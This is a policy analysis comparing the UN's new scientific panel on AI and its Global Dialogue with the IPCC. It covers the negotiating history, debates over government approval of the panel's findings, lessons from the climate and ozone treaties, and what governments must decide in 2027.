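The panel could easily have looked more like the IPCC. On 19 February 2025, early in the negotiations, the Group of 77 (2025), the developing countries' bloc, asked for a similar structure, with a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states to lead the work, and working groups of independent scientists. Oweke remembers the bloc wanting considerably less, only a loose link. Both accounts may be right if the bloc lowered its demands as the talks went on.

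Costa Rica and Spain, which led the negotiations, did not take up the idea at first. Their discussion paper, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), described a panel of independent experts and proposed a committee to oversee the selection of members. Two weeks later the Group of 77 said it "strongly rejects" the committee. The group wanted a structure with several tiers, giving governments and scientists separate jobs to balance "political legitimacy and scientific credibility".

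The drafts that followed first moved towards the bloc's position and then away from it:

| Version, 2025 | Governments' link to the panel | How members would be chosen |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 19 March | The General Assembly elects a 40-member advisory committee, which contributes to reports | The Secretary-General appoints a separate committee of 20 experts |
| First revision, 15 May | A "Plenary on AI" meets twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give input | A committee of 20 appoints the 40 members; states nominate half the committee |
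| Second revision, 4 June | No plenary; the panel updates the General Assembly once a year "to hear views" | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the Assembly appoints |
| Third revision, 24 June | Updates up to twice a year | As before, with at most two members of any nationality |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | Updates come from the co-chairs | The duty to consider states' nominations disappears |
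| Final resolution, 26 August | Unchanged | The duty to consider states' nominations returns |

Members of the advisory committee in the March draft would have served in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by a civil society project, a separate expert committee would have been in charge of all the reports. The May draft came closest to what developing countries had asked for, but even that draft did not let governments approve the panel's findings. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), governments in the Plenary could discuss the panel's work and give it input.

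In June, UN General Assembly negotiators removed the Plenary and added "independence" to the panel's guiding principles. Richer countries had wanted this, and France told the Assembly a year later that it had sought the panel's complete independence during the talks. The phrase "to hear views" was what remained of the Plenary. It lets governments speak but does not oblige the panel to change anything.

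Almost nobody liked the June draft. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights group Global Partners Digital, reports that the developing countries' bloc said it could not support the text. Global Partners Digital itself had the opposite objection, that states had gained too much control over choosing members. Both complaints were fair, because the draft removed governments' forum for discussing the panel's work and gave the Assembly a direct say in choosing the panel's members.

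The Group of 77 then regained a little of what it wanted on membership. The final resolution restored the promise to consider governments' nominees, which UN General Assembly negotiators had dropped from their July text. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the group joined the consensus but stressed again that it wanted the panel and the Dialogue to continue "under a strong intergovernmental framework".

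By 2026 some of the bloc's members were themselves defending the panel's independence. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs*, India's ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), told the panel to keep strictly to the mandate governments had agreed, but also to avoid becoming "a forum for political negotiation". Governments that cannot control the panel may well want to prevent others from controlling it.

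### Does approval win governments over?

The best testimony for government involvement comes from Jean Ripert, the French official who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate treaty. He told Agrawala that because the IPCC was intergovernmental, many officials had learned about climate change and become more willing to negotiate. He considered this key to the signing of the treaty.

The attendance figures are consistent with this. The number of countries from outside the OECD at IPCC plenaries rose from 14 at the first, in 1988, to 48 in 1990 and 98 in 1995. Ripert had chaired the IPCC's committee on the participation of developing countries, so he was well placed to judge but not neutral.

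But Ripert credited government involvement in general, not line-by-line approval in particular. The formal rule requiring such approval came a year after governments signed the treaty, but officials had already approved the 1990 summaries, so approval may have helped. Officials could also have learned a good deal by reviewing drafts and questioning the authors, without the power to delete sentences.

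Bolin argued that many countries distrusted assessments they had played no part in. That is a reason to include scientists and officials from all over the world, which the UN AI Panel does to some extent by drawing its members from every region. But this argument, too, does not show that every government must agree to every line.

The right to take part is worth much less to some countries than to others. Hughes found that only about half of the IPCC's 195 members regularly sent anyone to its plenaries, and only about a quarter were active. At a 2010 session in South Korea, ten countries used 69% of the speaking time from the floor. Brazil and Saudi Arabia were the only developing countries among them. That session was about how to run the IPCC, and approving a summary demands even more technical knowledge. Under a consensus rule, a small delegation has the same formal power as the Americans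 or Saudis, but very little chance to use it if it has not had time to study the draft.

A dispute in July 1995 is a better argument for government control. In a chapter on the social costs of climate change, economists had valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Governments refused to approve the working group's report, which had never happened before. The values differed because they were estimates of what people could pay to reduce their risk of death. But deciding whether to add up damage in this way is an ethical judgement. Agrawala also suspects the authors had ignored critical reviewers.

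AI assessments involve similar judgements, such as how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against faster growth in a poor country. Independent experts can get these wrong as easily as economists did in 1995. Agrawala also notes that for many developing countries, the plenary is the only place where they can openly ask whether authors took comments from those countries' experts seriously. Someone needs to be able to ask the AI panel the same question, but they could do so at the twice-yearly meeting with the co-chairs if governments saw a draft and the panel published its replies.

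### Does approval make the findings too mild?

The political scientist Peter Haas thinks science influences governments more when scientists keep their autonomy. He is known for the idea of an epistemic community, a network of experts whose authority in their field helps governments work out what their interests are. Hughes reports that Haas sees the IPCC as an attempt by governments to regain control after the scientists of the 1980s pushed climate change up the agenda too quickly.

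That is close to what some American officials later said about their motives. The ozone negotiations also support Haas, because small assessments led by scientists came before the 1985 convention, but influential governments already wanted a treaty. The AGGG was about as autonomous as a group of experts can be, and most governments did not know what it was doing. Haas is probably right that autonomy makes experts more persuasive to a government that is already listening, but autonomy does not get a government's attention.

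The United States has recently turned away from both the IPCC, whose summaries it had helped to approve, and the International AI Safety Report, which governments could not veto. Its policy therefore does not clearly favour either side of the debate over government approval.

The other objection to approval is that a text everyone can accept will understate the danger. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes, Oppenheimer and colleagues reviewed comparisons between projections and later outcomes. They found that IPCC scientists had underestimated important changes more often than they overestimated them, and called this "erring on the side of least drama".

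Sea level is the clearest example of the IPCC understating change. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012) calculated that the sea had been rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate of 2 millimetres. They also found that temperatures had risen almost exactly as the IPCC projected.

Governments do not seem to be the main cause. Brysse and colleagues blame the habits of scientists, who worry more about raising a false alarm than about missing a real danger. In the 2007 report, for example, scientists left possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of their main sea-level range because they could not model them well. Excluding government delegates would not have changed that decision, because the scientists made it themselves.

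Approval may still add some caution. Agrawala describes the negotiated conclusions as vaguer and more hedged than those of Villach or Toronto, but also easier to defend scientifically. Blunter wording is better only if the evidence supports it, and the warming limit proposed at the 1987 workshops, for example, was blunt but poorly supported.

The UN AI Panel has already had the same difficulty, even though governments did not approve its text. Ressa told the Assembly in June 2026 that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings needed the most negotiation. She gave this as her reason for calling the report a floor. An independent panel that seeks unanimity will also lose some of its strongest claims, though for different reasons from the IPCC's.

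### The dispute over the IPCC's next reports

Government control can also delay a report before debate over its text begins. The IPCC's seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023, and governments have still not agreed on when its main reports should come out. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which covers UN environmental meetings, some governments want the reports in time for the 2028 review under the Paris Agreement, while others want more time to study them before approval.

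Both groups said they were trying to include developing countries. Those that favoured more time had a point, since a small ministry cannot study three very long drafts as quickly as a large one. But governments need the extra time largely because they will have to approve the result. If they were only advising, a country that missed the deadline could send its comments late or publish them separately without delaying the reports.

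At the late 2025 session, delegates again agreed only to let work continue for another year, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported considerable frustration. A government that doubts the value of a 2028 review has little reason to hurry, and under a consensus rule it can justify the delay by citing only the quality of the work.

Climate science can probably withstand delays from government approval because its main findings change slowly, but AI assessments could not. The UN panel's members wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half. A week or two of approval, plus several weeks for governments to prepare, would have taken up much of that time. A year-long dispute would have made much of the report's material on capabilities useless.

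### Could governments approve a report by vote?

Governments could approve the text without consensus. In 1997 Agrawala suggested letting a large majority of governments approve IPCC summaries, so that one or two could not hold up the rest. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written while the resolution was still under negotiation, sets out a version of this for the UN.

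Under one proposal, the General Assembly would elect a council of 40 member states for three-year terms. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, without direct ties to governments or industry, would write the yearly report. The council could change the wording only if two-thirds of its members supported each amendment. Any state that lost a vote on an amendment could add a footnote of dissent. The council would try to approve the final report by consensus, but a two-thirds vote would be enough.

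Changing the experts' wording would have taken a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes in a council of 40, so a single government could not have deleted a sentence, as it sometimes can at the IPCC. The proposal would also have made governments take a public position on the findings, which the actual UN panel does not do.

The proposal by Morse and colleagues has two serious weaknesses. The first is that 27 governments could overrule the experts on a matter of fact. IPCC authors can refuse a change that contradicts their evidence, but the proposal includes no such protection. The second is how the council's votes would be divided. If its seats matched the membership of the UN General Assembly, the developing countries' bloc would hold about 28 of the 40, enough to amend any sentence without a vote from a rich country. The bloc is far too divided to do this often, and the proposal would reserve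 some seats for each region and try to include the leading AI countries. Even so, richer states that opposed a much looser link to governments were unlikely to accept it. A coalition led by the United States or China could also gather the 14 votes needed to block a whole report.

A better compromise would be to let governments comment on the draft and publish signed objections in footnotes, while the experts kept the final say over the text. Ireland's nominee used a similar right in the interim International AI Safety Report without delaying the report. A country that objected to a finding would at least have to explain why, whereas at the IPCC it can avoid explaining by persuading others to delete the sentence.

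### What weaker control probably means for AI

Because governments don't approve their text, the AI assessments are likely to contain more findings that particular governments dislike. For example, the UN panel's preliminary report compares the American and Chinese shares of AI computing power. Governments cut similar comparisons between countries from the climate summary in 2014, and they would probably have resisted this one in a line-by-line approval session.

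The June meeting also gave some idea of the amendments governments would have proposed. India wanted as much attention to opportunities as to risks, Russia wanted strict political neutrality and nothing on military uses, and China wanted open-source technology and help for developing countries. None of these requests is extreme, but together they would probably have produced a longer report with a weaker warning about safeguards.

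The drawback is that governments have made a weaker commitment to the AI reports than to IPCC summaries. Once they have approved an IPCC summary, they are generally not supposed to question it in other negotiations, including the climate talks. No such understanding applies to the AI reports. A government that finds the panel's conclusions on loss of control inconvenient can truthfully say it never agreed to them.

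The first real test should come in 2027, when the resolution requires the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue to consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. UN General Assembly members will then have to negotiate their own text, and they may spend much of the time arguing over evidence that an approved summary would have settled.

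## Did the climate panel bring about a treaty, and could the AI panels do the same?

The IPCC probably helped governments agree on a climate treaty in 1992, but it did not get them to cut emissions deeply. Governments agreed on an ozone treaty and made deep cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals without an intergovernmental panel, because the most powerful countries wanted a deal and the main producers could accept one. AI has few leading producers, as CFCs did, but it lacks most of the other advantages that ozone had. Neither AI assessment feeds into treaty negotiations, and the best evidence of their influence so far concerns laws in California and China.

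### From the 1990 report to Rio

Governments began arguing about emissions before the IPCC had published its first report. When 66 countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in 1989, most hoped to limit carbon dioxide as they had just limited CFCs. According to the American Institute of Physics, drafts called for freezing emissions by 2000 and then reducing them. The United States refused to consider a deadline, and Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union followed its lead. The conference ended by asking industrialised countries to stabilise their emissions "as soon as possible".

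The IPCC's first report followed in August 1990. Its scientists concluded that the world had warmed but that natural causes might explain much of the warming, and they expected to need another decade to be confident that greenhouse gases were responsible. They predicted about 3 °C of further warming before the end of the twenty-first century if emissions grew unchecked. Agrawala singles out their statement that temperatures would then rise faster than at any time in the past 10,000 years. By most accounts, that statement did a lot to get treaty talks started. The summaries on impacts and policy responses had much less effect, partly because the experts agreed less on those subjects.

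Governments also had to decide where to negotiate. Tolba preferred quiet, technical talks like those on ozone, and in October 1989 a small task force began turning the work of the IPCC's policy group into possible treaty provisions. Brazil and Mexico distrusted both the IPCC and the task force. They saw climate change as a question of development, not a purely technical one, and wanted the UN General Assembly to take charge. The United States eventually supported them. In December 1990 the Assembly created the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, which kept the treaty talks separate from the scientific assessment.

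The committee first met in February 1991 and held four more sessions before the Rio de Janeiro "Earth Summit" of June 1992, where more than 150 states signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. They promised to work towards stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but did not specify that level. Most countries had wanted mandatory limits on emissions, but President George H. W. Bush's administration would accept only voluntary ones.

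### What the panel can take credit for

The panel's clearest contribution was an account of climate change that governments found hard to dismiss. A historian of the negotiations, quoted by the American Institute of Physics, wrote that the science group's report "seized the intellectual high ground from the moment it was published". American officials could still object to the cost of cutting emissions, but they found it harder to argue that scientific uncertainty was a reason to wait.

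The IPCC also gave the negotiators a head start, because its policy group had already discussed what a convention might contain. Bolin briefed every session of the committee. Ripert, who chaired the talks, told Agrawala that the treaty would "definitely not" have been possible without the panel.

Governments could probably have agreed on a climate treaty without the panel. At the summit where they signed it, they also signed a treaty on biodiversity, which had no intergovernmental panel behind it. Agrawala thinks the climate science of 1985 was good enough for a bare framework treaty, and that the obstacles were political. The panel helped with those obstacles by involving officials from many countries, but it is easy to imagine other ways of reaching a weak treaty.

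The panel remained useful after Rio. Countries that had promised to report their emissions needed to count them in the same way, and the IPCC and the OECD developed the methods that became the international standard. This work affected what governments did more directly than most of the panel's warnings did.

The IPCC did not always give the treaty negotiators what they needed on time. In 1994 Ripert's successor, Raúl Estrada Oyuela, accused the panel of a "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome", because it had helped to create the convention and was now refusing to feed it. The panel had postponed a workshop from April to October, too late for the negotiators' August meeting. It later introduced short technical papers, which took about six months to prepare.

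None of this produced deep cuts in emissions. After Rio, few governments went beyond cheap improvements in energy efficiency. In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, rich countries pledged significant cuts by 2010, but the US Congress refused to act on it. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024. Nearly every government made a pledge under the 2015 Paris Agreement, and many strengthened theirs in 2021, but the American Institute of Physics considers these efforts far from sufficient.

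Emissions might have grown even faster without the convention, so their growth does not prove that it achieved nothing. But the IPCC became more certain with each report while emissions kept rising, so a lack of scientific agreement was probably not the main obstacle to cutting them. Agrawala wrote in 1997, shortly before Kyoto, that the reports had done much to start and sustain concern but considerably less to shape what governments did next, and that judgement has held up well.

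### Ozone without an intergovernmental panel

The Vienna Convention, which 20 countries signed in March 1985, required no cuts in CFCs. The American Institute of Physics calls it a "toothless expression of hopes". Scientists then reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to restrict specific chemicals. CFC emissions fell sharply over the following decade.

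UNEP coordinated the scientific work behind the ozone agreements, with little involvement from governments and far fewer formal rules than the IPCC later adopted. The ozone process had better results than the IPCC, which may be because of its method or because ozone was an easier problem.

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest was DuPont, an American firm. Governments could therefore regulate a few factories, whereas carbon dioxide comes from almost every power station, car and furnace. DuPont also said in 1986 that it could probably have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

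The politics were easier too. Agrawala notes that the United States and most other OECD countries strongly supported the protocol, while Japan, Russia and the major industry groups had stopped opposing it. There was no such consensus on climate, and the American fossil-fuel industry fought any binding deal. He concludes that the position of powerful governments, and the economic strength of the lobbies against them, may matter more than the quality of an assessment.

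This explanation is persuasive, but governments partly created the favourable conditions. Industry groups had insisted that regulation would be ruinously expensive, but it eventually saved the world economy money. Companies had much more reason to develop substitutes once they expected limits on CFCs. Scientific assessment probably also made some difference by helping to convince the governments that led the talks.

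The ozone hole was also something people could see in a picture. Climate negotiators at Noordwijk had nothing comparable to show the public.

### How much can a few cases prove?

Adding acid rain and biodiversity gives four cases, which is still very few.

| Problem | First general treaty | Intergovernmental panel beforehand? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain in Europe | 1979 | No | Limits on sulphur pollution, later extended to other chemicals |
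| Ozone | 1985 | No | Binding restrictions in 1987; CFC emissions fell |
| Climate | 1992 | Yes | Weak commitments; emissions kept rising |
| Biodiversity | 1992 | No | Attention faded within a few years |

The pattern in this table probably arises because governments insist on controlling an assessment when they have a lot to lose, and those are also the problems on which they find it hardest to act. It is less likely that intergovernmental panels themselves make environmental outcomes worse. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of the panel from the difficulty of the problem.

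A treaty can succeed without an intergovernmental panel, as the ozone treaty did, and the climate case shows that having a panel does not guarantee deep cuts in emissions. But we can't tell from either case how much a panel improves the odds of success.

Comparing climate change with biodiversity and desertification offers some evidence that a panel can sustain interest in an issue. Agrawala observed that public and political interest in the other two fell after the Earth Summit, as it usually does after a big conference, while interest in climate change stayed high. No exceptionally hot summer explained the difference, and he gives part of the credit to the IPCC's second report. But he was not a detached observer, since he had worked on that report as an analyst, and a well-funded fight over fossil fuels would have kept climate change in the news anyway.

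The biodiversity treaty's members largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which suggests that an assessment also needs governments that are waiting for its answers. Governments were waiting for the IPCC's report in 1990 because they were then deciding whether to negotiate a climate treaty.

The American Institute of Physics cites a survey by political scientists that found that international environmental arrangements based on research and consensus had generally been surprisingly effective. But those arrangements combine treaties, money, rules and science, so their success does not show what the scientific panels contributed.

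### Which of ozone's advantages does AI have?

AI most resembles the ozone case in having few producers. Most of them are American or Chinese companies, so in theory two governments could regulate most frontier AI.

An AI model is much easier to copy than a chemical factory. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) points out that Chinese developers' models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, have become an important part of the supply of open-weight AI, which anyone can download and run. Governments could stop a company from releasing a new open-weight model, but they could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

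Refrigerators work about as well with substitutes for CFCs, but AI has no equivalent substitute. A company that gives up a more capable model gives up the product it wants to sell. The nearest substitute would be an equally useful system that people could reliably control, and the UN panel says that nobody can yet guarantee such control. The money at stake is also growing. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has risen about fivefold since 2023, according to Fudan University.

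The leading states do not favour a treaty either. The United States has rejected the UN panel, and a June 2026 executive order asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to new frontier models. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. China supports the UN process but is also building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries have signed up to, none of them Western. The United States has a rival group, Pax Silica, mainly to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Even the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months.

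Bengio complained to the Geneva Dialogue that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely setting the speed and direction of AI, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. A similar concentration made it easier to reach an agreement on CFCs, because the main companies and their governments came to accept limits, but the few actors steering AI could instead block an agreement.

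Industry's position is less settled. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that technology executives are themselves warning about the risks and disagreeing over whether development should slow down. The CFC producers also changed their minds, fairly late. But executives who sincerely want everyone to slow down may still refuse to do so first.

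If AI follows the ozone route, the first agreement might therefore be a narrow one between the United States and China. Participants in a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues suggested that it could cover how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models or how to report risks to the financial system. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without such cooperation.

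### What happened in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Estimates of attendance range from more than 3,000 (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*) to more than 4,200 (*Dialogue as Governance*, a 2026 analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!). The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

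Bengio and Ressa presented the UN panel's preliminary report, and Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN meetings. But governments had come mainly to talk about capacity-building. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

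The meeting's only formal outcome was an 18-page summary, which its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", as listed in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
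- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to coordinate.

Hardly any government would have disputed these points before the meeting, and none of the points mentions the panel's central warning about safeguards. They are also the co-chairs' observations, not a text that governments negotiated.

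The third point obscures a disagreement over human rights. EJIL: Talk! found that the statements from the developing countries' bloc, Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be grounded in human rights law. The statements also contained very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security. The analysis identifies access to AI and the ability to govern it as the subject most likely to produce actual commitments.

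The panel may still have influenced how the UN discusses AI. Some participants in the July discussion thought its report had broadened the UN's view of AI beyond capacity-building to include safety and security. This resembles the IPCC's early influence on the agenda, though in 1990 governments decided to negotiate a treaty after the IPCC's report.

### Laws that draw on the reports

Two examples of the International AI Safety Report influencing law come from the same discussion. Tanner and colleagues record that the public reporting provisions of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, draw on it and on a report the state had commissioned. Participants also said that the International AI Safety Report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks appears in Chinese AI law, where it is guiding efforts to track those risks.

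This evidence is encouraging but second-hand. The discussion's rules keep speakers anonymous, and "draw on" could mean anything from copying a definition to having read the same research. The UN panel's report was only three weeks old at the time, so nobody could have expected it to have shaped a law.

If the examples are right, the AI report has done something similar to the IPCC's work on counting emissions. Governments that classify risks the same way can compare their findings even without a treaty. California and New York have already coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. Because several of the leading developers are based in California, a state law there can apply to them without any agreement at the UN.

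Both places also had their own reasons to regulate. An assessment can give willing lawmakers ready-made categories, but neither example shows that the report persuaded a reluctant government.

### What governments have to decide in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a harder job than their predecessors because they must get governments to agree on the "common understandings" that the resolution requires. These will go to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) places in September 2027.

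The first co-chairs acknowledged that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation sees a basic tension in the UN's universal membership, which makes its decisions legitimate but also pushes them towards the least that all members will accept. The Geneva summary is a typical example of the result.

Timing is another problem, because the panel's next annual report is due in the same month as the Dialogue. Governments will have to do much of their negotiating with only the preliminary report and the thematic briefs, a difficulty similar to the one Estrada Oyuela faced in the climate negotiations. The panel could help by publishing a brief on the most disputed questions early in the year.

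The UN General Assembly resolution also says that the continuation of the panel and the Dialogue "may be considered and decided upon" at the September review, but it does not say what happens if governments cannot agree. It calls for annual Dialogues but names venues only for 2026 and 2027, so it is unclear whether there will be a third. The panel members' terms run until 2029, so the Assembly could leave them with a report to write and no Dialogue at which to present it.

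The resolution on the AI panel does not mention a treaty. On climate, the General Assembly adopted Malta's request for treaty recommendations soon after the IPCC first met, and set up a negotiating committee within about two years. The AI panel presents its findings to a meeting that can discuss them, and the "common understandings" are to inform the review and "further discussions". Governments that want an AI treaty would need a separate decision to start negotiations. A majority in the Assembly could make that decision without the United States, but the treaty would bind the United States only if it joined.
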